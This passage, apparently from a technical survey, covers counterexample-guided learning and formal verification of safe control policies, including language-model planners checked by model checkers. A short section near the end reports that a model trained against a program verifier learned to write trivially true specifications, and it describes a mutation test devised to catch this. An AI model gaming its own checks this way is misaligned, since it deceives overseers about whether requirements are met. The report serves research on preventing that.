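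Finding a certificate would then require only ordinary policy evaluation, followed by a check. So far, Abate and colleagues have tested this on a 20 × 20 grid, where they could compute values exactly. For eight requirements, the certificates were valid exactly when the policy satisfied the requirement, and PRISM confirmed the results. Abate and colleagues leave tests in continuous spaces to future work.

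Approximation errors could be a serious problem there. If the target is 500 steps away and γ = 0.99, W is about 99.3 and falls by less than 0.007 in the next step. A neural network would have to represent W with an error below one part in ten thousand to preserve this decrease. The theorems also apply only to policies that satisfy the requirement with probability 1, which excludes most uses of threshold safety. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for the same broad class of requirements with any probability threshold, but its algorithms need polynomial dynamics and controllers.

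### The cost of more dimensions

The main objection to all these methods is that the computation they need grows very quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in five. Abate recommends certificates partly because they avoid the huge finite models that abstraction produces. But checking a neural certificate cell by cell brings back much of this computation.

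Kong and colleagues measured the growth on a family of systems that differ only in their dimension, with a required probability of 95% and a fixed policy:

| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

These numbers come from splitting only the worst cells. Neustroev and colleagues' method, which starts from a uniform grid, used 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three. Local refinement and tighter Lipschitz constants make one or more extra dimensions feasible, but the computation required still grows steeply with each one. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, which is far more than these methods can handle.

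Sampling avoids the grid but gives a weaker guarantee. Kong and colleagues also sample up to a million random states, freeze all but the last layer of a trained certificate network, and choose the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at every sampled state. Choosing these weights is a linear program, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the state dimension. For a ten-dimensional system, the method took 94 seconds and gave a bound of 99.9994%.

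This bound is valid only if the conditions hold everywhere. The samples establish only, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold except in a region with at most 0.013% of the probability under the sampling distribution. If the samples are uniform, this is also the limit on the region's share of the volume. In ten dimensions, however, a cube with 0.013% of the volume has sides 41% as long as those of the whole state space. If the system's usual route passes through a region where the conditions fail, the certificate is not reliable evidence that the system is safe.

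## When the environment's model is learned from samples

Most of the checks described so far use a model, or a finite list of models, supplied by a designer. Often no such model is available, so the learner has to estimate one from runs of the real system. The checker's proof then applies only to the estimate. A policy that passes may still fail on the real system, and a counterexample may come from an error in the model rather than a fault in the policy.

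Both errors can easily occur in the narrow passage, where the policy that always picks Slow crashes with probability 0.0164. Suppose a designer who does not know the probabilities tries Slow 1,000 times. On average, 10 tries end in a crash. If the limit is 0.015, the policy is unsafe, but if only 8 tries end in a crash and the robot stays in Narrow 390 times, the estimated crash probability is 8/610, or 0.013, and the policy passes. More than 40% of samples of this size lead to a false pass. If the limit is 0.02, the policy is safe, but a sample with 13 crashes and the same 390 stays gives 13/610, or 0.021, and the checker refutes the policy. About one sample in five contains at least 13 crashes.

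Replaying the counterexample on the real system shows whether the predicted failure is real or comes from an error in the learned model. In a deterministic system, one run is enough. If the failure does not occur, the model is wrong at the first step where the run departs from the prediction. If outcomes are random, the tester has to compare their frequencies over many runs with the model's predictions.

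### Black-box checking

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis developed black-box checking for deterministic systems whose inner workings are unknown. The tester can only reset the system, feed it inputs and observe its outputs. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, describe the method as a loop:

1. Learn an automaton that imitates the system, using a variant of L\*.
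2. Check the automaton against the requirement with a model checker.
3. If the check fails, feed the counterexample's inputs to the real system. If the system also violates the requirement, report the violation. Otherwise, give the run to L\* to correct the automaton, and go back to step 1.
4. If the check passes, feed random inputs to both the automaton and the system. If their outputs differ, give that run to L\* and go back to step 1. If no difference appears, report that no violation was found.

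Step 3 tests whether a counterexample is spurious by checking it against the real system, whereas Clarke and colleagues check it against a detailed model. Every counterexample reveals either a real violation or an error in the automaton.

A reported violation is certain to be real, but the procedure can miss violations. For example, a lock with a six-digit code might have a fault that appears only after the correct code is entered. A random code has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the fault, so the automaton will probably pass step 4 even though it lacks the faulty state. Testing can rule out such hidden states only if the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states.

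### Learning the probabilities as well

*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) extends L\* to systems with random outcomes. Its algorithm, L\*MDP, learns the states of an MDP as well as its transition probabilities. It assumes that the next output always reveals which transition occurred. One example is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a button press, produces coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise resets. The output shows which of the two happened, so an observer always knows the machine's state. The grid robot from the background section violates this assumption because, when it tries to move from one gray cell to another, it sees gray whether or not the move succeeds.

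In its ideal form, the algorithm can query the exact probabilities of the next output after any sequence of inputs and outputs. In practice it runs the system repeatedly and stores counts in the observation table. Shijubo and colleagues give an example with inputs a and b and outputs p and q:

| History | Next output after input a | Next output after input b |
|---|---|---|
| p | p 15 times, q 15 times | q 25 times |
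| p, a, p | p 5 times, q 5 times | q 12 times |

The frequencies are the same in both rows, so the algorithm treats the two histories as one state. In general, it compares rows with a Hoeffding bound, as Mao and colleagues do when they merge histories. Their algorithm works with a fixed set of recorded runs, while L\*MDP chooses what to try next and concentrates on histories it has rarely sampled. In experiments with about the same amount of data, L\*MDP produced more accurate models.

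Shijubo and colleagues use L\*MDP for the learning step in ProbBBC, their probabilistic version of black-box checking. The model checker PRISM then computes the policy most likely to satisfy a given formula in the learned MDP. This policy is a controller if the formula describes reaching a goal, or a test that provokes crashes if the formula describes a server crash.

The policy bases its actions on states of the learned MDP, which the tester cannot observe in the real system. ProbBBC therefore feeds the real system's outputs to the learned MDP and follows the state there. After 5,000 runs, it tests whether the observed success rate is consistent with PRISM's value. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

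N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, which is about 4,600 for ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence.

If the rates differ, ProbBBC searches the recorded runs, shortest first, for a history after which the real system's output frequencies differ from the model's. L\*MDP uses this history to correct the model. If ProbBBC finds no such history, it compares the model and the system on random inputs, as in step 4 above.

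One experiment, on a slot machine with 471 states, shows how much the replay contributes. The aim is to win the main prize within a limited number of steps. ProbBlackReach, an earlier method, collects most of its data with its current best policy. The table shows mean probabilities over 20 runs of each method.

| Step limit | Best possible | ProbBBC | ProbBBC without replay | ProbBlackReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
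| 8 | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.243 | 0.321 |
| 11 | 0.460 | 0.459 | 0.050 | 0.440 |
| 14 | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.005 | 0.482 |
| 17 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.030 | 0.480 |

Without replay, ProbBBC tests the model only on random inputs and usually fails to find a good policy. Replay tests the part of the model that the policy depends on. Replay matters less when the machine shows less detail and the learned model is smaller. In that version, with a limit of 11 steps, ProbBBC reached 0.461 with replay and 0.434 without.

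ProbBlackReach sometimes settles on a poor policy because it rarely tries anything else. On a robot grid with 72 states, it reached the goal with an average probability of 0.07, while ProbBBC averaged 0.67, which is about the best possible. However, ProbBBC needed 1.5 million steps on this grid and 15 million on the slot machine. Shijubo and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the real system with probability 1 as the number of samples goes to infinity, but they give no bound on the error after a finite number of steps.

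### Continuous environments

In a continuous environment, the same state almost never occurs twice, so L\*MDP cannot collect counts for it. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) groups similar states first. Its method, CASTLE, starts with 2,500 recorded runs of an already trained agent. It reduces each state to a few informative features if necessary, and sorts the states into 128 to 512 clusters. Mao and colleagues' algorithm then learns an MDP from the sequences of clusters and actions. It can split a cluster into several model states if the cluster's future depends on how the system reached it.

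PRISM computes the policy most likely to reach the goal in this MDP. CASTLE runs the policy in the real environment for 50 episodes, adds these runs to its data and learns a new MDP. This cycle usually runs 25 times in total. Because the early models are inaccurate, a run may reach a cluster that the model did not predict. CASTLE therefore tracks several possible model states and gives more weight to those whose clusters are close to the observed state.

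The learned models are small compared with the data. For CartPole, about 500,000 recorded states yielded an MDP with 213 states, and its policy balanced the pole for 195 steps on average. For a simulated moon landing, the MDP had about 1,100 states. Its policy landed successfully in 81% of episodes when people chose the features, but in only 35% with automatic feature selection.

CASTLE's feedback consists of new runs, whether or not they fail, so its loop is not strictly counterexample-guided. PRISM's result does not carry over to the real environment because CASTLE's model includes only observed transitions and may omit a dangerous one. Jin and colleagues' graph of boxes, by contrast, covers every real run.

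### Practising inside a counterexample

A real robot can be damaged while it is learning, but the methods above assume that trial runs are harmless. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, Ji and Filieri (2023) try to reduce the number of accidents during training by moving some of the practice into small simulators.

Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate to

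(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. For continuous states, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The loop works as follows:

1. The learner explores the real environment, initially without any knowledge of it. A statistical test interrupts exploration if the rate of unsafe episodes probably exceeds the limit.
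2. The method divides the explored states into boxes and estimates the transition probabilities between them from the recorded runs. Every unsafe state found so far must lie in a box marked as unsafe. A small share of the safe states may also lie in these boxes.
3. An optimiser looks for small critical subsystems in this abstract model, in which the learner is too likely to fail. To obtain several different ones, it excludes some of the actions it selected before.
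4. Each subsystem becomes a simulator. The simulator draws a transition between two boxes and then replays a recorded transition between states in those boxes. If the learner enters an unsafe box, it receives a penalty and lowers its estimates for the actions that led there.
5. Exploration resumes with the new estimates.

Every complete run in a subsystem ends in an unsafe box, so the learner encounters failures much more often than it would outside the subsystem. Some of these failures may be spurious, because an unsafe box can contain safe states. If no recorded transition matches the one the simulator draws, the method discards the run. This matching is also a form of replay, but it uses old data instead of new runs.

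The table compares the guided learner with standard Q-learning on the first two tasks and with a standard DQN on the others. The rates are averages over training.

| Task | Required rate of safe episodes | Standard | Guided | Reward, standard | Reward, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.753 | 0.78 |
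| Mars rover | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.86 |

Ji and Filieri's method reduced safety violations by about 29% on average compared with the standard algorithms. They report a reduction of 40.3%, but that figure is the average relative increase in the rate of safe episodes.

The method does not guarantee safe exploration. The learner discovers a danger only by encountering it, and can still choose any action afterwards. The average rate of safe episodes stayed below the required rate on all four tasks, although the learner needed no further practice on the discrete grid after the first 1,000 episodes. Ji and Filieri show that the process eventually converges to a policy that meets the requirement and has the highest reward, if one exists, but they give no limit on the number of accidents along the way.

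### What a finite sample can prove

As in Angluin's bound for random tests, a failure with probability r stays absent from N independent trials with probability (1 − r)^N. The largest r for which this is at least 5% satisfies

(1 − r)^N = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N.

If no failure occurs in N trials, the probability of failure is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For example, after 1,000 trials without a crash, the upper bound is 0.3%.

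The bound assumes that the trials are new to the learner, which may otherwise have adapted to them during training. Even with new trials each time, a loop that tests many candidates has many chances to accept a bad one. If 20 candidates in a row have failure probabilities just above 3/N, each has an almost 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A loop with many rounds therefore needs a stricter confidence level for each test.

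A model checker combines many estimated transitions, so small errors can add up. Suppose that for every state and action, the estimated probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most ε. We can then imagine the model and the real system running side by side and making the same transition with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. They agree for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, so the probability of failure within H steps differs by at most

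1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, the difference can be as large as 0.18. A policy that fails with probability 0.01 in the model might therefore fail with probability 0.19 in reality. The actual difference is often smaller, because many errors cancel each other out or do not affect safety.

For a requirement without a time limit, even a tiny error in the model can make the result meaningless. If the real system fails with probability 0.0001 at every step and the model omits this, the policy stays safe forever with probability 1 in the model but probability 0 in reality. The real system fails within 10,000 steps with probability 0.63.

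Testing complete runs avoids the accumulation of errors, because each run includes the effects of all its steps. About 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the failure probability, whatever the number of states. But the result applies only to one policy and one time horizon, so each change to the policy requires new runs.

### A complete loop for charging batteries

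Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, use complete runs in this way. Fast charging tends to age lithium-ion batteries faster, so they train a controller to balance charging speed against capacity loss. The controller sets the current every 15 seconds based on the time and on measurements such as voltage and temperature. It must charge the battery to 90% within 80 minutes (320 steps) without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C.

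The simulator solves detailed equations for the battery's chemistry, which are too complex for an ordinary model checker. The verifier therefore simulates 10⁵ charging runs with random starting voltages, temperatures, manufacturing differences and degrees of wear. At each step it records only a label, which shows which of 20 intervals the charge level falls in and whether the voltage and temperature are within their limits.

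The verifier then cuts each run into overlapping sequences of six labels. These sequences become the states of a finite graph, and one sequence can follow another if its first five labels match the other's last five. The graph contains every sampled run, but it also combines pieces of different runs, which may create runs that the real system cannot produce. Coppola and colleagues give an example in which a number between 0 and 1 halves at every step, with label A above 1/4 and B otherwise. With sequences of two labels, AA can follow itself, so the graph contains the run AAAA, although no real run has more than two A's. Using sequences of three labels removes this error.

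The first candidate, a single neural controller, failed the check. The counterexamples were starting conditions from which the controller could violate the specification. These were spread fairly evenly, so Coppola and colleagues divided the starting conditions into a regular grid of four voltage ranges by two temperature ranges. They trained a separate agent for each of the eight regions. The combined controller, which selects an agent at the start of charging, passed the check in the second round.

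The final graph has 166 states, and 13 of the sampled runs are enough to produce all of them. The fewer runs are needed, the less likely a new run is to show behaviour missing from the graph, so the statistical bound depends on this number. With at least 99.9999% confidence, a run from a new starting condition meets the specification with probability at least 99.956%.

The confidence level accounts for the chance that the 10⁵ samples were unrepresentative. The probability of 99.956% applies to new draws from the same distribution in the same simulator, and it allows up to 444 failures per million draws. These failures could be concentrated in a few batteries. If one battery in 3,000 had an unusual combination of properties, it could fail on every charge without violating the bound. Coppola and colleagues have not yet tested the controller on physical batteries.

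A simpler calculation gives a stronger bound for this one requirement. All 100,000 runs met the specification, and (1 − r)^100,000 = 10⁻⁶ gives r ≈ 0.00014, about a third of the 0.00044 above. However, the graph can be used to check other properties without new runs. For example, Coppola and colleagues used it to show that the battery reaches 50% charge within 33.75 minutes, with the same probability and confidence.

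The loop is complete, but it provides little evidence of the value of counterexamples. They showed that the first controller had to change, but they were spread so evenly that they did not influence where the regions were divided. The second controller also received eight times as much training in total. Eight agents trained from the beginning might have passed in the first round.

### A rule that never appeared in the sample

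A learned model can be exact almost everywhere and still lack a rule that decides whether a policy works. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies this problem in code world models, which are simulators that a language model writes as programs. A planner uses such a program to choose actions. The program passes its test if it reproduces a sample of real transitions.

To isolate the problem, Aguilar Martín handwrote a model of a cart on a track and left out only the rule that a wall stops the cart. There is a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind the wall. The planner simulates many possible action sequences in the model, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again. The test uses random runs of 80 steps each, and the model fails it only if a run hits the wall.

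| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return with the correct model | Return without the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.0000002 | 17.77 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 0.17 | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.91 | 17.77 | 0.94 |

With the wall at position 8, the wrong model passes in 63% of cases. The planner then drives the cart into the wall and keeps pushing, because the model shows a clear path to the large reward. This happened in all 20 episodes at every wall position tested. With the correct model, the planner goes left and collects the smaller reward.

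This test compares samples, but a model checker would not have found the error either. It would have correctly proved that the cart reaches the large reward in a model without a wall. A stricter tolerance would not help, because the model is exact wherever the cart does not hit the wall. Testing the finished model on 40 new runs would reduce the chance of a false pass from 63% to 40%. For a 95% chance of hitting the wall at least once, the test would need about 260 runs, or about 1,250 with the wall at position 10.

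Random tests are particularly likely to miss errors at abrupt changes in the dynamics, such as collisions with walls. If the model and the real system both have Lipschitz constant L, an error of size η at one point shrinks with distance but stays above zero at every point closer than η/(2L). A large error in a smooth system therefore covers a whole region, which makes it easier for random tests to find. A wall changes the velocity abruptly, so no finite L applies and the error can be confined to the moment of impact.

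Replaying the planner's own behaviour would expose the missing wall much faster than random tests would. Only 1.1% of random runs hit the wall at position 8, but the planner using the faulty model hits it every time, so a single run on the real system would show that the model is wrong. ProbBBC's replay works on the same principle. Replay is less effective if the policy rarely encounters the missing rule. If that happens in one run in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

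## Language models as the learner

A language model can write a candidate policy from a task description in plain English. Its training text covers subjects such as traffic rules, so its first attempt is often roughly right. The candidate is a list of steps or a short program, but the model checker needs an automaton, so the loop needs an extra translation step, which can introduce errors.

### Fine-tuning on a model checker's verdicts

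Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to write better driving plans. Fine-tuning of this kind usually relies on people to compare pairs of answers, but here a model checker did the comparing. For a task such as "turn right at the traffic light", the method works as follows:

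1. The language model writes several plans as numbered steps.
2. A second query asks it to rephrase each plan using only ten listed observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser turns the rephrased steps into a finite automaton with one state per step.
4. The method combines this automaton with a hand-built model of the environment, which defines how traffic lights, cars and pedestrians can change from one step to the next.
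5. NuSMV, a model checker for systems without probabilities, tests the combination against 15 traffic rules in temporal logic, from every possible initial state.
6. Of any two plans for the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer.

Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 such pairs and used them for direct preference optimization (DPO). If π₀ is the original model and π the model in training, DPO increases the margin

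log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one. The average share of rules that a plan satisfied rose from about 60% to above 90%, and it also rose on tasks that were not in the training data.

For the right turn, the original model's plan was to move forward on green, look left for cars, look right for pedestrians, and then turn. NuSMV found a run in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left while the vehicle is checking for pedestrians. The plan does not include a second look left, so the vehicle turns in front of the car. Under the fine-tuned model's plan, the vehicle checks for cars and pedestrians together, just before turning.

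The language model never received this counterexample. The preferred plan in each DPO pair depended only on how many rules each plan satisfied, so the model had to learn from many pairs what makes a plan better.

### A checked plan and an unchecked model

A score of 90% on 15 rules means that plans break an average of 1.5 rules each. If each rule failed independently in 10% of plans, about 21% of plans (0.9¹⁵) would satisfy all 15.

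Scoring a model by the number of rules it satisfies can also reward the wrong behaviour. Only three of the 15 rules require the vehicle to move, so a vehicle that never moves satisfies at least 12, or 80%, which is well above the original model's score. The fine-tuned model did not learn to keep the vehicle still, but the scoring alone would not have prevented it.

If a plan passes every check, its automaton is proven to obey the rules in the environment model. That proof does not cover the fine-tuned language model that wrote the plan. Training only makes good plans more likely, and the model may still produce a bad one for the next task or when sampled again on the same task, so every new plan needs its own check.

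Fine-tuning reduces the number of attempts needed to produce a plan that passes the check. If a fraction p of plans pass, the loop needs 1/p attempts on average, so raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the average from 5 attempts to 1.25. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks every plan of a software agent before execution. It verifies that each tool call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run complies with the given policies. Long plans remain a problem for model checkers. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had model-checked plans on the scale of realistic software tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

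### Programs, prompts and learned verifiers

Later work changed both how plans were written and how verification results were used. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini write plans as robot programs. Fixed parsing rules, rather than a language model, translated these programs into automata. After fine-tuning on 100 plans that had passed verification, the model satisfied each of three driving rules with nearly 100% probability. Adding one worked example to the prompt did about as well without fine-tuning.

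The same paper presents a theorem that, for any safety requirement, verified plans remain safe when a robot runs them one after another, provided the step between them causes no violation. This holds for rules about neighbouring steps, such as "do not move in the step after seeing a pedestrian", but not for every safety requirement. For example, two plans that each send one signal both obey the rule "signal at most once", but running both breaks it. For such rules, the combined plan must also be checked.

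Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, leave the language model unchanged and improve its prompt. After each check, a language model receives the share of violated rules as feedback and suggests changes to the prompt. On the main driving test, fine-tuning with DPO still scored higher, at 0.978 compared with 0.860. The order changed when both methods moved from an outdoor robot to other machines without further training:

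| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LAD-VF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Each score is the average share of rules satisfied over a robot's 20 tasks. The paper lists only two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm, so the evidence from these new robots is limited. Still, the drop for DPO shows that a fine-tuned model's score on one robot may not carry over to another.

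*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model checker with a learned verifier so that rules can stay in plain English. A language model judges whether a plan obeys a rule and explains why. A small network, trained on 400 plans labelled by NuSMV, then estimates whether this judgement is correct. The verifier was right at least 95% of the time for the two driving robots and about 90% for a robot dog and a drone. Fine-tuning a planner on plans that RepV rated highly gave compliance rates 10% to 20% above those of other fine-tuning methods.

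RepV's statistical estimate, which the paper calls a probabilistic guarantee, is reliable only for plans similar to those used for calibration. With one verdict in ten or twenty wrong, RepV is useful for selecting training data, but it does not prove that any particular plan is safe.

### Showing the model what went wrong

Other methods give the language model the counterexample itself. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a function h that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A simple planner then keeps moving to a state with a lower value, so h effectively defines a policy. The planner always reaches the goal if h is "direct", which means that every non-goal state it can reach this way has a next state with a lower value.

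The checker searches for a state where the language model's function fails. It returns the state, its value and the values of all possible next states, and the language model writes a new function. Across ten kinds of planning task, the loop needed 3.4 candidates per run on average, while an earlier method always generated 25 and kept the best. Evaluation took about 11 minutes per kind of task instead of 206 hours of computing time, mainly because the checker stops at the first failure.

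This comparison does not isolate the value of the counterexamples, because the earlier method gave the language model no feedback. Passing the check is also not a full proof, because the check covers only the training tasks and a function passes a task if the checker finds no failure within 30 seconds. However, the functions remained direct on nearly all of the much larger test tasks.

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback more systematically in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*. Their language model has to find a regular expression from example strings labelled as matching it or not. In (ab)\*, the star means that "ab" may repeat any number of times. Stars can be nested, and deeper nesting makes the task harder.

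The checker has the correct expression and builds an automaton for all strings on which the candidate is wrong. It takes counterexamples from this automaton, which can be individual strings, such as S2#run and S8#run, or clusters, such as S[0-9]#run, which covers all ten digits. In the most elaborate version, the language model also analyzes why its last attempt failed, and tries up to three times to repair a candidate that is invalid or contradicts known examples.

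The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found a correct expression. The extended notation also allows operations such as negation.

| Feedback | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 3 | Simple, depth 4 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, up to 3,000 | 50.8% | 27.0% | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Clustered counterexamples | 92.1% | 61.9% | 23.8% | 68.5% |
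| The same, with reflection and repair | 100.0% | 77.8% | 38.1% | 74.1% |

Clusters helped more than individual strings. With reflection and repair used in both cases, switching from strings to clusters raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7% on simple expressions of depth 2, and from 61.1% to 77.8% on extended ones. These figures come from one run on each of about 20 expressions. A cluster describes a whole type of mistake, whereas a list of individual strings may repeat the same mistake many times.

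The benefits of reflection and repair were less consistent. On extended expressions of depth 2, the version without reflection scored 88.9%, compared with 77.8% for the full method. Counterexamples also helped a stronger model less. At depth 3, the full method raised the success rate from 19.0% to 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 75.0% to 85.7% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

All the target expressions correspond to automata with three to nine states. L\* would learn any of them with at most nine equivalence queries, although it also needs membership queries, which the language model did not have. The language model had up to 12 rounds and still failed on most expressions of depth 4. It can use counterexamples well, but unlike L\*, it is not guaranteed to make progress with each one.

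### Errors in translation

The checker's proof applies only to the automaton and formulas it receives, so an unsafe plan may pass if the automaton differs from the written plan. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing a plan can introduce mistakes, but expect fine-tuning to make them rarer. However, fine-tuning discourages only mistakes that make a plan fail, since a mistake that lets a bad plan pass raises the plan's rank.

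The published NuSMV code for the original right-turn plan shows how large such errors can be. The plan checks for cars from the left and pedestrians on the right, but the code checks for cars from the right and ignores pedestrians.

The code for the improved plan has a subtler timing problem. The paper defines the combined system so that the vehicle observes and acts in the same step, but the code uses each observation to choose the action for the next step, and a car may arrive in between. If cars can appear at any time, the code breaks the rule against turning right when a car is coming from the left, although Yang and colleagues report that the plan satisfies all 15 rules.

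Errors in translating the plan into an automaton matter less if the robot executes the automaton instead of the text, because the proof then covers what the robot runs, as it does with a controller extracted from a neural network. The automaton may not match the intended plan, but it still satisfies the formulas.

The formulas still contain errors. The first of the 15 rules, □(pedestrian → ◇stop), only requires the vehicle to stop at some point after seeing a pedestrian, so a vehicle that drives straight through a crossing and stops at the next junction satisfies it.

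Language models increasingly write the formulas too. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues used GPT-5 to translate both plans and their expected behaviour for a model checker. The resulting verdicts on whether plans were valid had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.3%. The translations almost always had perfect syntax but were less reliable in meaning. A parser can detect invalid syntax, but a model checker can't tell when a valid formula has the wrong meaning. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes checking the meaning as an open challenge.

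One remedy is to show people what a formula allows. *As You Wish* (2026) presents a system for agricultural robots in which language models write both the mission and the formula. Before using the formula, the system generates sample runs that satisfy it, and a person or another language model decides whether they match the request. A few samples can expose a badly wrong formula but may miss an error that affects only unusual runs.

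The problem gets worse when a model is rewarded for passing a check against requirements it wrote itself. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained with a program verifier learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. In *TLA-Prover* (2026), Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues tried to prevent this while training a model to write system descriptions and the properties these should satisfy. If a property passes the model checker TLC, their method makes a small change to the property, such as reversing an inequality, and runs TLC again. A property that still holds after the change probably doesn't constrain the system, so it does not get full credit.

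Training with this reward raised the number of solved problems from 4 to 9 out of 30, and all nine properties passed the second test. A variant trained with DPO passed TLC on seven problems, but one of its properties was always true.

The test has two gaps, however. One of the possible changes negates part of the property. If the property holds in every state, its negated version always fails, so this change cannot expose an empty property. The test can also miss a property that is meaningful but too weak. For a counter that should stay between 0 and N, "0 ≤ count" passes the test because "0 ≥ count" fails as soon as the counter rises, but the property still allows the counter to exceed N.

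## What a passed check proves, and when the loop ends

The loop returns only policies that pass the check. If the checker is sound, meaning that it passes a policy only if the policy meets the requirement in the model, then every returned policy meets the requirement in the model, even if the learner is unreliable.

The argument doesn't depend on earlier rounds either, because the returned policy is the last candidate the checker examined. If the checker wrongly refutes a good candidate in round 3, the loop loses time, but the final verdict is still correct. A loop can therefore use fast, unreliable tests to find failures and save the sound check for candidates that pass them.

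### What the argument assumes

The result is a statement about a model, a formula and the policy that the checker read. It applies to a real robot only under four assumptions:

- The model is accurate. In the narrow passage, always picking Slow crashes with probability 0.0164. If the real chance of a crash on each slow attempt is 0.013 instead of 0.01, the total becomes 0.013/0.61, or 0.0213, which exceeds the limit of 0.02.
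- The formula expresses what the designer wants. A robot that never enters the passage also avoids every crash.
- The checker's algorithm, code and arithmetic are correct.
- The robot runs the policy that the checker read, with the same inputs. The proof is void if the robot runs the original neural network instead of the extracted controller, or if its camera confuses two colours that the model treats as different.

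More rounds of the loop do not make these assumptions more likely to hold. A learner that optimises its policy in a faulty model may even exploit the fault, as the planner did when its model lacked a wall.

### Termination with finitely many candidates

A sound loop may still run forever. It is certain to end if three conditions hold:

1. There are only finitely many candidates, say K.
2. Every counterexample rules out the candidate that produced it.
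3. The learner remembers all counterexamples and never proposes a candidate that one of them rules out.

Under these conditions no candidate can appear twice, so the loop ends after at most K rounds, either with a safe policy or with no candidates left. If the counterexamples rule out only policies that really fail, running out of candidates proves that no candidate is safe.

Under threshold safety, a large enough set of failing paths or a critical subsystem meets the second condition, but a single crash path usually does not.

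The third condition matters even with very few candidates. Suppose a robot has to cross a hall from door A or door B, and it can keep left, keep right or stay in the middle. It hits a pillar if it starts at A and keeps left, and a cabinet if it starts at B and keeps right. The middle is safe from both doors. A learner that uses only the latest failure may switch from left to right after the crash from A, and back to left after the crash from B. It can repeat these switches forever, because each one fixes the latest failure but allows the other. A learner that remembers both failures rules out both sides, so it chooses the middle and finishes in the third round.

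Retraining a neural network usually doesn't meet the third condition, even if the learner stores every counterexample, because the retrained network may still fail on some of them. Many retraining loops therefore stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The bound of K rounds is often too large to be useful. For the four-node controllers in the grid example, K is 16¹². *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, by Jha and Seshia, relates the number of counterexamples to the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out the right candidate. If only one candidate is right, no loop can always find it with fewer examples.

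The teaching dimension can be as high as K − 1. Suppose a lock has 999 possible codes and there are 1,000 candidate programs. Each of the first 999 accepts a different code and no other, and the last accepts none. To prove that the last program is right, a teacher has to show that the lock rejects all 999 codes. Jha and Seshia also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard. However, a safety requirement usually allows many safe policies, and the loop can stop at the first one it finds. This is how CPLUS could find a 53-node controller in two rounds.

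### Infinitely many candidates

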